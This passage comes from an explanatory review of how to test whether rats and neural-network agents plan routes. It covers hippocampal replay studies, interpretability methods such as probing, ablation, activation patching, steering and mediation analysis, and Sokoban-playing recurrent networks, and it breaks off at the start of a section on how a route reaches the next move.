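Deceuninck and colleagues used this design in their first task, interrupting ripples on a third of the trials in each session. The pulses came both while the rat was learning which arms it had visited and while it was choosing, so short-term harm to either process should have lowered its score. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether rats plan with ripples, and the researchers found no effect.

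The timing problem is easier to solve in a network. If the experimenter freezes the weights and clears the network's memory between episodes, one episode cannot affect the next.

### Removing the route

To test whether a network needs a route, the experimenter can erase what the probe reads and leave the rest of the activations alone. Let $g$ be the activations at one square, $w$ a direction of length one from which the probe reads the route, and $m$ the average of $w \cdot g$ over many boards. The edited activations are

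$$g' = g + (m - w \cdot g)\,w$$

The edit sets the route signal to its average value, which usually disturbs a network less than setting it to zero. In the two-route maze with the goal at A4, the experimenter would make this edit at A1, A2 and A3 before the agent leaves C1.

Any edit can do some damage, so the control is an edit of equal size in a random direction $u$, also of length one and at right angles to $w$:

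$$g_{\text{control}} = g + |m - w \cdot g|\,u$$

If the experimenter switches off whole units instead, the control should switch off the same number of units from the same layer, chosen at random from those with similar activity. The effect net of control is

$$E_{\text{remove}} = S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{route}}$$

where $S$ is the proportion of mazes in which the agent reaches the goal. Suppose that over 500 mazes, the agent succeeds in 96% when left alone, 90% after the control edit and 58% after the route edit. The raw drop is 38 points, but an arbitrary edit of that size costs 6, so the net effect is 32. If the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way.

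One random direction could be unusually harmless, so the experimenter should try many. If editing the route were no different from editing a random direction, the route edit would have a 1 in 100 chance of doing more damage than all of 99 random edits.

### Swapping in another route

Removing the route can show that a network depends on it, but swapping in a different route can also show that the route determines where the agent goes. The swap is a form of activation patching that uses values from a donor run in which the agent follows a different path. In the two-route maze, the donor run could keep the goal at A4 but have a wall at A2, so that the agent goes right.

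Copying a whole layer from the donor would copy its representation of the wall too, and the agent might then turn right because of the wall. A narrower swap copies only the directions that the probe reads:

$$g' = g_{\text{recipient}} + P\,(g_{\text{donor}} - g_{\text{recipient}})$$

Here $P$ keeps the part of the difference that lies along the probe's directions and discards the rest. The control uses the same number of random directions, scaled so that the change has equal length. The outcome is $p$, the proportion of runs in which the agent takes the donor's route:

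$$E_{\text{swap}} = p_{\text{route}} - p_{\text{control}}$$

If the agent takes the donor's route in 71% of runs after the route swap and 6% after the control swap, the net effect is 65 percentage points. Copying the whole layer provides an upper benchmark. If the agent takes the donor's route in 88% of those runs, the route swap achieves (71 − 6)/(88 − 6), or 79%, of the whole layer's effect. The remaining 21% might come from the wall, or from parts of the route that the probe misses.

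A second control uses a donor from another board where the agent also goes left. That swap disturbs the network in a similar way but should leave its choice unchanged.

### Steering towards a worse route

Steering an agent towards the best route is uninformative, because it would usually go that way anyway. The better test is to steer it towards the eleven-move route while the five-move route is open. Bush and colleagues' method allows this. The experimenter could add the probe's directions for "up" at E2 and E3 and for "never" at A2 and A3. Leaving C1 and its neighbours unedited makes the edit less likely to act directly on the next move.

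The control adds random directions of equal length at the same squares. For 200 mazes of this kind, the results might be:

| | Long route to the goal | Short route to the goal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4 | 194 | 2 |
| Random directions | 10 | 180 | 10 |
| Route directions | 124 | 62 | 14 |

The net effect is the share taking the long route under steering minus the share under the control:

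$$E_{\text{steer}} = \frac{124}{200} - \frac{10}{200} = 0.57$$

The agent fails to reach the goal in 7% of steered runs and 5% of control runs (last column), so steering redirects it with little extra damage to its ability to reach the goal. If most steered runs had failed, the experiment would have shown only that the edit breaks the agent.

Steering is an awkward test for planning because an agent that evaluates its routes might predict that the inserted one is longer and return to the short one, whereas an agent that follows any route it represents would take the inserted one. The experimenter should therefore decode the route again after the edit. If the network has restored the short route before the agent moves, taking that route is compatible with planning. If the long route is still there and the agent takes the short one anyway, the decoded route is probably not guiding it.

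### Edits outside the normal range

A large enough edit will change almost any network's behaviour, including by putting it into a state that no real board would produce. Checking each unit separately is not enough, since the combination may be abnormal even if every number is ordinary. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is:

$$d(g') = \sqrt{(g' - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (g' - \mu)}$$

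where $\mu$ is the average of the normal activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how the units vary together.

Suppose two units each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Moving both up by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0, while an equally long edit that moves one up by 1 and the other down by 1 gives about 4.5. A random control of the same length as the route edit can therefore be much more or less abnormal, so the experimenter should match the two on this distance as well. It also helps to start with weak steering and increase it gradually. If the behaviour changes only when steering takes the activations well outside their normal range, the result is weak evidence about how the network usually works.

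### Copies that hide a dependence

An agent may keep working after an ablation because it has the route in two places. Suppose that it succeeds in 96% of mazes normally, 95% without the copy in one layer, 94% without the copy in another and 40% without both. The separate losses are 1 and 2 points, but the joint loss is 56. The excess,

$$56 - (1 + 2) = 53 \text{ points},$$

shows that each copy was covering for the other. The matching control removes two random sets of components together. As with edits to the goal, the experimenter has to repeat the ablation on every pass.

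The rat brain may have a similar backup. den Bakker and Kloosterman (2025), in *Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex are involved in spatial tuning*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex and could predict rats' upcoming choices from its activity. About 81% of the neurons there did not change their firing after hippocampal ripples, and the prediction did not seem to come mainly from responses to ripples. The reviewers thought the evidence for some of the paper's claims was incomplete. Still, if the prefrontal cortex can hold a choice by itself, a rat could lose its ripples and choose well even though replay had helped to form the choice earlier.

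Redundancy can also be used to explain away a failed test. To guard against this, the experimenter should train a new probe on the activations after the ablation. If the new probe can still read the route, the ablation was incomplete, and the agent's success is weak evidence about whether it needed the route. If no probe of reasonable size can find the route anywhere and the agent still succeeds, it probably did not need the route.

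### Damage to perception

The activations that encode a route may also encode the locations of the walls and the goal. An agent that can no longer detect the wall at A2 will choose badly even if its planning is intact. After each edit, the experimenter should check that separate probes can still decode the locations of the walls, the goal and the agent.

A behavioural check is to run the same edits in mazes with only one way to go, where the agent has to perceive the board but has no route to choose. Suppose it succeeds in these mazes 97% of the time after the control edit and 93% after the route edit. The route edit then lowers success by 4 points relative to the control, compared with 32 points in the mazes with a choice. Damage to simple perception does not explain the remaining 28 points.

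Inbound trips were a similar control for Jadhav and colleagues, since the rats still had to recognise where they were. But outbound trips are also harder, and performance on a harder task may suffer more from any disturbance. *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay* reports that stimulating rats' brains with light while they ran disturbed their theta sequences but left replay during rest intact. These rats also did worse on the more demanding part of an alternation task, and the deficit persisted after the stimulation stopped. In a network, the experimenter can make the comparison fairer by adding clutter to the one-way mazes until the unedited agent fails as often there as in the mazes with a choice.

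## Is the route read by the circuits that choose the action?

An intervention can show that changing a decoded route changes an agent's behaviour, but the readout test is needed to show whether the circuits that choose the action read the route.

Experimenters can often decode information that the circuits choosing the action never use. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate this with an imaginary experiment in which a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. The person relies on a brain area that represents how ripe the apple is. Activity from that area also spills over into another area that plays no part in judging ripeness. A decoder could find ripeness in both areas, but the spillover is not "functional", Pohl and colleagues' term for activity that the brain uses downstream.

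### From decoding to representation

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, reconstruct the argument that leads researchers from decoding to representation, and then reject it. They mostly discuss brain scans, but a decoded route invites the same inference. The argument has four premises:

1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart from neural activity, the activity contains information about them.
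2. If the brain represents something in the joint activity of many neurons, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a form the rest of the system can use.
4. A linear decoder, such as a linear probe, works enough like the brain's own circuits to stand in for them.

The conclusion is that successful decoding is good evidence of what the brain represents.

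Ritchie and colleagues dispute the fourth premise. They accept that neurons could do what a linear decoder does, but point out that the decoder will use any difference that improves its accuracy, including differences the brain ignores. For example, the visual area MT specialises in motion, and most of its cells respond to the direction of movement, while fewer than half the cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Yet in one set of brain scans, decoding accuracy was 86% in the primary visual cortex and only 65% in MT, so someone judging by accuracy alone would pick the wrong area as the one specialised for motion.

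Ritchie and colleagues think that a link between decoded information and behaviour helps to show that the brain uses the information, but is not enough. The information can correlate with whatever drives behaviour and still be in a form that later circuits cannot use. For example, a maze agent's map of distances from the goal would correlate with its path, but later layers would still have to work out the route.

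The fourth premise is easier to check in a network, because the experimenter can look up the weights of the next layer. If that layer multiplies the activations $g$ by a matrix $W$, then adding the probe's direction $w$ changes what it computes by

$$W(g + w) - Wg = Ww$$

If $Ww$ is zero, the change has no effect on the layer. For example, suppose a probe reads the route from the difference between two units, while the next layer uses only their sum. Raising one unit and lowering the other by the same amount changes the decoded route but not the next layer's input from those units. If $Ww$ is not zero, the change reaches the layer, although later layers may discard it.

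### Information that is both present and used

*Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a stricter definition of a neural code, one that includes only the features of neural activity that carry information about a stimulus and that the animal uses to choose its action. For example, the timing and number of a cell's spikes may both depend on the stimulus, but if the cells that receive the spikes respond only to their number, the timing is not part of the code.

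Activity can predict both the stimulus and the choice even if its information about the stimulus doesn't affect the choice. Suppose one unit in the maze agent tracks which side the goal is on, and another tracks a tendency to turn left that drifts from trial to trial. If the action circuits use only the second unit, the two units together predict both the goal's side and the turn, but the information about the goal doesn't affect the turn.

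Errors can help identify information that can be decoded from the brain but isn't used. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged shapes while in a brain scanner. Researchers could decode shape category from early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly. In the lateral occipital cortex, they could decode it only on correct trials, which makes that region the better candidate for what people used. The software toolbox *MINT* includes a measure called intersection information, which estimates how much of the information in neural activity informs behaviour.

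Because such statistics are still correlations, Panzeri and colleagues combine them with interventions. They also distinguish instructive populations of neurons, which supply the information behind a choice, from permissive ones, which affect performance in other ways, such as by changing attention. Silencing either kind could make an animal fail, so a drop in success after silencing is weak evidence that the animal was reading a route from those cells.

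### Does the prefrontal cortex read replay?

The prefrontal cortex is a plausible reader of replay because it helps animals evaluate and choose between options. Shin, Tang and Jadhav (2019), in *Awake hippocampal-prefrontal replay mediates spatial learning and decision making*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus together while six rats learned a W-shaped track in a single day. The task had the same rules as in the experiment where Jadhav and colleagues interrupted ripples.

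At the centre well, where the rat had to choose the outer arm it had not just visited, hippocampal replay did not predict its choice. Of 202 forward replays of the two outbound paths, 111 matched the path the rat then took and 91 matched the other, a difference small enough to be chance. At the outer wells, replay did favour the path the rat was about to take, by 169 to 103. But from there the rat only had to return to the centre, which Jadhav's rats had learned to do normally with their ripples interrupted. Rats seemed to need ripples only for the outbound trips, where replay did not predict their path.

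The researchers measured how closely firing was correlated between pairs of hippocampal and prefrontal cells, both while the rat ran each path and during each replay. The more similar the correlations were during running and replay, the more strongly the two areas were reactivating that path together. When the hippocampus replayed the path the rat would take, this joint reactivation was stronger for that path than for the alternative, but there was no such difference when it replayed the alternative. For upcoming paths, the effect appeared only late in the day, when the rats were getting about 84% of outbound trips right.

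Shin and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus supplies the options and the prefrontal cortex selects one. But if the rat had already decided, prefrontal cells that encoded the decision could have responded more strongly when a replay happened to match it. Gillespie's group suspects that the coordination between the two regions reflects good performance but does not produce it. They note that by the time this coordination appeared, the rats were replaying less than once per trial.

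If the prefrontal cortex reads replay, hippocampal activity should precede prefrontal activity, and it tended to in recordings cited by Shin and colleagues. But Yu and Frank found that while rats were running, prefrontal activity predicted when the hippocampus would represent places other than the rat's current location (*Prefrontal cortical activity predicts the occurrence of nonlocal hippocampal representations*, 2021). The two regions may therefore influence each other.

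The prefrontal cortex and hippocampus can also produce sequences separately. A talk abstract on World Wide's *Awake Immobility* page describes rats switching between two rules in a plus-shaped maze. Prefrontal replay correlated with better switching and hippocampal replay with worse, and the two occurred independently. In *Entorhinal cortex represents task-relevant remote locations independently of CA1*, Aery Jones, Low and colleagues (2026) report similar independence in mice between the entorhinal cortex and CA1, the part of the hippocampus where most replay is recorded. An action circuit could therefore receive information about distant places without reading it from hippocampal replay.

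The prefrontal cortex might also read the hippocampus mainly while the rat is moving. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Tang, Shin and Jadhav (2021) found that hippocampal theta sequences represented the alternatives, while prefrontal theta sequences predicted the choice. This fits the suggestion by Gillespie's group that replay maintains memories and a separate planning process uses them through theta sequences. But Tang and colleagues also found that replay was impaired before errors, and Gillespie's group did not.

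There is better causal evidence that rats use the hippocampus in the moments before a choice. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* describes rats that waited in a start box before searching for food in a sand-filled well. Some had learned to find the well by its place in the room and others by its direction relative to their own body. Inhibiting hippocampal activity before they set off caused errors only in rats that relied on the well's place in the room. Whether the hippocampus guides a choice therefore evidently depends on the rat's strategy. But inhibiting the hippocampus is much cruder than changing one decoded destination, so the experiment does not show that the rats were reading out a route.

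### Cells that respond to replayed rewards

To evaluate a replayed route, the brain would need to register whether the route leads to food. The ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region, could help, because its dopamine cells signal when a reward is better or worse than expected. Gomperts, Kloosterman and Wilson (2015), in *VTA neurons coordinate with the hippocampal reactivation of spatial experience*, recorded 84 VTA cells in five rats, and 47 of the cells responded to reward.

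The reward-responsive cells changed their firing rate by an average of 28% from baseline around ripples that contained a replay, and by 15% around other ripples. A difference remained when the researchers matched the ripples for the number of hippocampal spikes, so the cells were not simply reacting to stronger hippocampal activity.

These cells also tended to fire when the replay reached a reward site, if 84 milliseconds are allowed for the signal to arrive. The effect was small. Reward sites made up about 47% of the replayed places that coincided with the cells' spikes, compared with about 45% of all replayed places (p = 0.048). The effect was also no stronger before correct choices than before errors (p = 0.6). The VTA therefore seems to receive some of the content of replay, but there is no sign that the rats used this signal for their next choice. The result fits value learning at least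 as well as planning.

Lansink, Goltstein and colleagues (2009), in *Hippocampus Leads Ventral Striatum in Replay of Place-Reward Information*, found that in sleeping rats, hippocampal cells that encode places reactivated shortly before ventral striatum cells that encode the associated rewards. This order suggests that replayed content reaches areas outside the hippocampus. But a sleeping rat has no immediate choice to make, so this is not evidence of planning.

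### How a reader would pick the right replay

In Gillespie's eight-arm maze, most replays before a choice showed arms the rat was not about to enter, and on many trials none showed the upcoming arm. If a few of these replays were plans, the circuits that choose the action would need some way to tell them from the rest. Gillespie's group knew of no evidence that the brain selectively routes or evaluates replays in this way.

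Suppose a rat replays five different arms before it chooses, and one of them is the plan. A circuit that follows one of these replays at random will pick the plan 20% of the time, even if the plan is always right. The rats returned to a known goal much more reliably than that, so either their brains selected among replays better than chance or replay did not guide them.

Timing is one possible cue to which replays bear on the next choice. Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017), in *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch*, found that replay just before a rat set off, or just after it arrived, favoured the current path, while replay during long pauses did not. The task-focused replay also predicted how accurate the rat's next decisions would be. A circuit that chooses the action could therefore ignore all replay except that in the last moments of a pause. But this cue does not support a planning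 account of the eight-arm maze, where even the last replay before a choice predicted that choice poorly.

The prefrontal cortex could also act as a filter, responding only to replays that match what it is already representing. That would fit Shin and colleagues' results. But the filter would need a rough representation of the right path before the replay arrived, so most of the choice would already have happened elsewhere.

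Jensen and colleagues propose a mechanism that works without distinguishing plans from memories. They predict that each replay changes prefrontal activity, making the replayed moves more likely if the path turns out better than expected and less likely if it turns out worse. Replaying an old goal would then do no harm if the rat already expected nothing there. But replaying the current goal should usually encourage a visit, and Gillespie's rats showed no sign of that. Recording from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex during such a task would test the prediction directly by showing whether prefrontal activity shifts after each replay, and in which direction.

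If a network represents several routes, the experimenter can look for the selector by editing one route at a time. Suppose the maze agent represents both a left-hand and a right-hand route and is about to go left. Small edits to its representation of the left-hand route should then affect its action more than equal edits to that of the right-hand route. If a wall at A2 makes the agent prefer the right, edits to the right-hand route should have the larger effect.

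### Blocking the path from route to action

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate step. To apply it to the two-route maze, the experimenter first has to identify a pathway that runs from the activations encoding the route to the layer that chooses the action. With the goal at A4, the procedure is:

1. Run the agent normally and record the signal that travels along the pathway.
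2. Run it again while steering the decoded route towards the eleven-move path, and count how often the agent takes that path.
3. Repeat the edit, but replace the signal on the pathway with the one recorded in the normal run. The edit can still affect the rest of the network, but it cannot reach the action by this pathway.

The results might be:

| Run | Agent takes the eleven-move route |
|---|---|
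| No edit | 8% |
| Route edited | 88% |
| Route edited, pathway blocked | 13% |
| Route edited, another pathway of similar size blocked | 86% |

The edit shifts the action by 88 − 8 = 80 percentage points. After blocking, 13 − 8 = 5 points remain. The share of the effect that ran through the pathway is

$$\frac{80 - 5}{80} \approx 94\%$$

With 500 independent runs per condition, the 95% margin of error on the remaining 5 points is about 4 points, so the true share could be between about 89% and 99%. Blocking the other pathway removes only 2 of the 80 points, so the large drop isn't a general effect of having a connection carry an outdated signal.

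The experimenter should also try the reverse, leaving the route unedited and sending the edited signal along the pathway alone. If the agent now takes the long route 83% of the time, the pathway produces 75 points by itself, which agrees with the first result. The two results will disagree if the network has a backup pathway. Blocking only one pathway might leave 76 of the 80 points, as if it carried just 5% of the effect, while sending the edit along that same pathway might produce 78 points. The experimenter would then have to block both pathways at once, as with duplicate copies of a route.

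The blocked pathway should start at the activations that encode the later moves and leave out connections that carry other information. Every influence on the action has to pass through the final layer, so blocking all of that layer's input would give a share of 100% for any edit, whether or not the edit involved a route. In a chess network, a natural candidate is an attention head (a component that moves information between squares) that carries information about future moves. As with ablations, the experimenter has to repeat the block on every pass.

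In a simple version of this test, Jensen and colleagues zeroed the input their agent received from its rollouts, and most of the rollouts' benefit disappeared. They knew which input to zero because they had built the connection themselves. In a network that learned to play without a built-in planner, researchers would have to find the connection as part of the test.

### Effects that bypass the route

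Editing a route can change behaviour in the expected direction even if the circuits that choose the action never receive the route. Suppose the maze agent estimates how much reward it will get, and has learned to abandon its usual turn whenever the estimate is low. Steering its route towards the eleven-move path lowers the estimate, because that path to the food is longer, so the agent goes right instead of left. It appears to have followed the inserted route, and it passes the intervention test, but anything else that lowered the estimate would have had the same effect.

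Mediation analysis can show whether the route affects the action mainly through the reward estimate. Blocking the direct pathway from the route to the action might leave 78 of the effect's 80 points, while blocking the connection from the reward estimate to the action might leave only 5. The experimenter can confirm this explanation by lowering the estimate without changing the route. If the agent still turns right, it did not need the route's content.

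An effect that passes through a value estimate can still be consistent with planning, because a planner has to evaluate its routes. The agent might score the left-hand and right-hand routes separately and take whichever scores higher. The action circuits would then use the routes through their scores, so the pathway to test runs from route to score to action. The experimenter can check this by making one route look longer and seeing whether only that route's score falls. Editing a route just before the choice would not change values learned offline.

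A side channel is harder to notice. The direction that the experimenter adds to change a distant part of the route may also raise the activity of units that encode the next move, such as the next-action channels in Sokoban networks. The agent would then turn right because the edit had set its next move directly. If blocking the pathway from the later moves leaves 72 of the 80 points, only 10% of the effect ran through the route. The experimenter can then repeat the edit while holding the next-move units at their normal values, except where the route itself changes them. If the agent turns left again, the decoded route was not controlling the turn.

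## Sokoban networks against the four tests

In networks that play Sokoban, researchers can trace a decoded route to the connections that determine the next move. They have direct evidence on three of the four tests, but only a few suggestive examples on the goal-change test.

Most of the evidence comes from two networks of the same design, one trained by Bush and colleagues and the other by the research organisation FAR.AI. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied the FAR.AI network's behaviour and probed its activations. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then traced how that network's weights produce the route.

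### The game and the network

A Sokoban player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playing area. The FAR.AI network earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

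*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design, a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a layer whose memory is laid out as a grid, with each square updated from the squares around it. The network stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before each move, for nine layer updates in all. Each run of the stack is called a tick. One update carries information only one square in each direction. The network also circulates board-wide averages and maxima, but these do not give locations. The design has no built-in procedure for searching or for predicting what a move will do.

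Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. After a billion training steps, their network solved 99% of ordinary test levels, while three designs with built-in planning structure solved between 56% and 84%. When they tested it with seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by only 3.5%. They also let the network run for up to ten steps at the start of a level before it could move, which improved its results on a harder set of levels by about 5%. The extra steps did not improve the results of a simpler recurrent network.

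### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found the same benefit in their own network. Giving it six thinking steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved from 76.6% to 81.3%.

They also found that the network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduced its reward. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five moves. Six thinking steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early cycles. In another test, they stopped a cycle just before it began and gave the network the same number of thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the network then followed its original path for 30 moves or more. When they retrained it with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty, it used that action in place of many of the cycles. The circling therefore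 seems to be useful mainly because it gives the network more time to compute.

The network uses some of that time to avoid early mistakes. On levels it solved only with six thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too soon when it didn't have those steps. This doesn't establish planning, because the extra steps might only improve the network's analysis of the current board. Researchers had to examine its activations to find out whether it was planning.

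### What the probes read

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read two properties of each square:

- Agent approach direction: whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
- Box push direction: whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction it will next push one.

Each property has five possible values: the four directions and "never". Most squares are "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each value, it combines how often the probe is right when it gives that value with how many of the true cases it finds. It then averages the five results with equal weight.

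The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. Giving them a three-by-three patch instead of a single square helped a lot on the raw board but hardly at all on the activations, so the network evidently stores each arrow at its own square. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because a small patch of the raw board leaves out distant walls and targets.

The decoded routes improved with time. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded its route after each tick. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the routes matched the agent's later behaviour better after more ticks. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that the routes also grew longer. On hard levels, the F1 score rose by 0.96 points per move while the agent walked in circles, compared with 0.60 points at comparable times when it did not.

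Bush and colleagues designed a set of levels in which the obvious first push is a mistake. The agent starts beside a box that it could push onto a target at the mouth of a corridor. Another box and target lie at the far end, and filling the near target seals them off. The agent solved at least half the levels without any thinking time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. A search that spreads square by square would take longer for a longer corridor, while better analysis of the current board would not obviously do so.

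In the examples from the longest corridors, the decoded route at first led straight into the near box, which is the mistake the agent makes when it has no time to think. During the thinking steps, the route grew backwards from the far box until it reached the corridor's entrance, and the first push then changed. The probe therefore picked up an error before the agent could make it, whereas a probe that merely solved the level would not have shown that error.

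The network also passes the prediction test on ordinary levels. FAR.AI's probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 moves ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues trained and tested the probe on hard levels, of which the network solves only 43%, so a probe that found the right solution would often have mispredicted the network's pushes. The evidence would be stronger with a baseline that is given the whole board and the network's usual habits, and with tests on levels where two routes are equally good.

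### Building a route on one level

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that they could read the route without a probe. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. In 59 of the 96 channels, which the researchers call path channels, these numbers represent future movement. Twenty path channels are for boxes, ten are for the agent and 29 mix several directions. A strong value in a "box-right" channel at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

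Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network store two pushes for the same square. If one box must cross a square going right and another must later cross it going down, a long-term channel stores the second push until the agent has made the first.

The network builds a route with its kernels, which are the small grids of weights that combine each square with its neighbours. A simplified update for the box-right channel along one row would be

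$$r_{t+1}(x) \approx \phi\big(\alpha\, r_t(x-1) + \beta\, r_t(x+1) + s(x) - \gamma\, d_t(x)\big)$$

where $r_t(x)$ is the box-right value at square $x$ on tick $t$, $d_t(x)$ is the box-down value there, and $\phi$ keeps the result within bounds. The term $s(x)$ is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are all positive, and each does a different job:

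- $\alpha$ extends a route forwards. Pushing a box right from $x-1$ puts it on $x$, where the next push can start.
- $\beta$ extends a route backwards from the target.
- $\gamma$ makes the directions compete, so a strong "down" at a square suppresses "right" there.

The same weights can erase a route. If $\beta$ is 0.8 and the square at $x+1$ is a wall with a value of −1, the wall subtracts 0.8 from the value at $x$. If that makes the value at $x$ negative, the next tick also lowers the value at $x-1$.

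All of this happens on one 20-by-20 level, which has four times the area of the boards used in training:

1. The network activates path channels beside the box and the target. One chain of arrows grows forwards from the box and another grows backwards from the target.
2. The backward chain climbs from the target through a box-down channel, since a box arriving from above must have been pushed down. At a junction it could continue or turn. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so box-down suppresses box-right and the chain continues upwards.
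3. The chain meets a wall, turns into a box-right channel and runs into a second wall.
4. The second wall has a strongly negative value, which spreads back along the chain and weakens box-down at the junction.
5. Box-right takes over at the junction. A new chain grows from there and joins the one coming from the box.

To test the fourth step, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at the second wall positive. The network then tried to run its route through the wall. They made similar edits in cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a route had faded next to a negative square. This prevented the fading in 85% of cases in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones. Short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, such as competition between directions.

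The researchers tested the competition between routes on a level with two equally good ones, down then right and right then down. The network activated both at first but soon dropped one. When they removed the kernels connecting the box-down and box-right channels, both routes stayed active.

Their account also explains why the network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 squares a side. The values faded along longer routes. Making the kernels that maintain the network's memory 20% stronger allowed it to solve levels up to 25 squares a side.

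This makes two rival explanations unlikely. A probe can't have computed the route, since the researchers read it directly from the channels. The network also can't have retrieved the complete route from memory, because it builds the route piece by piece on boards it has never encountered.

### Does changing the route change the play?

Bush and colleagues steered their agent in 200 levels where it could take a short or long path, and in another 200 where it could push a box along a short or long route. At every step, they added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had used that square. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they used directions of similar size from random probes. The table gives the average success rate and standard deviation over five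 probes of each kind.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probes | Agent's path: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| Second | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| Third | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The results for the agent's path look better but are less convincing because of the controls. The five random probes in the third layer succeeded on an average of 27.8% of levels, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one must have succeeded on more than two-thirds. A large disturbance along the short path may be enough to keep the agent off it, whatever the disturbance represents. When Bush and colleagues edited only the long path, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's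 route. The third-layer box result is therefore the best evidence that the inserted route matters, since random probes succeeded only 4.1% of the time in that test.

They also steered the agent towards better play. They built 200 corridor levels that it never solved without thinking time. Adding an arrow that pointed into the corridor, or one that moved the near box out of the way, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. General damage to the network would rarely improve play. The two edits did not work equally well in every layer, and in the second layer the box arrow did no better than random directions.

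Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues got weaker results on hard levels. Their agent-direction probe predicted well, with an F1 score of 72.3%, but editing the activations along its directions changed the agent's move as intended only 7.1% of the time. The success rate rose to 20.7% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked. Edits using the box probe succeeded 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% by the looser count.

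Bush and colleagues edited several squares in levels that had an open alternative, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the agent or box currently stood, in levels where many alternative moves would be bad. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the network usually found and returned to a better route, as we would expect from an agent that keeps evaluating its route.

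The probe itself was also part of the problem. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later edited the path channels directly and counted a success if they could make the agent take any move other than the one it was going to take:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent directions, using the probe | 20.7% ± 0.7 |
| Agent directions, using the channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Box directions, using the probe | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
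| Box directions, using the channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent and box channels together | 88.1% ± 1.9 |

The researchers conclude that the probes found a representation that was predictive but not causal, because the probes gave weight both to the path channels and to others that only correlated with them. That is plausible for the agent's directions. For boxes, the probe and channel scores differ by less than four points and their margins of error overlap, so the probe found something nearly as causal as the channels. The probe scores also come from the 2024 study, which may have used different levels. The channel score for the agent is low partly because these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers included moves when it was.

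A probe can be accurate and still give a poor direction for steering, so a failed attempt to steer with it is weak evidence that a network doesn't use its route.

To test whether the network needs the routes it stores, the researchers cleared the memory of a set of channels before each update and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Clearing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

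These reductions appear to be relative. The table's caption describes a percentage drop compared with the original network, and elsewhere the paper equates a 100% drop with solving no levels, even though the original network solved 76.6% of them. If so, the network still solved about 32% of levels without its stored routes, 69% without the other channels' memory and 45% without the random path channels.

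The comparison between the two groups of 37 channels is fairer, but the 37 other channels include those that hold the next move. The network recomputes that move each time, so erasing those channels' memory was likely to do little harm. The ablation shows that the network relies on routes it carries over from earlier moves, but not how well it would play if it could not represent a route at all.

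Changing a distant part of a route can also change which route the network chooses. On one level, a box could reach a target by a route of 13 squares or one of seven. When the researchers started the network with both routes two squares short of the target, it chose the 13-square route. When the 13-square route was three squares short and the other still two, it chose the seven-square route. This is only one level, but an agent that reads just the arrow at its current square would not respond to a change at the far end of a route. Together with the box steering, this result is enough for the network to pass the intervention test.

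### How the route reaches the next move

The network's weights show how a box route becomes a move of the agent:

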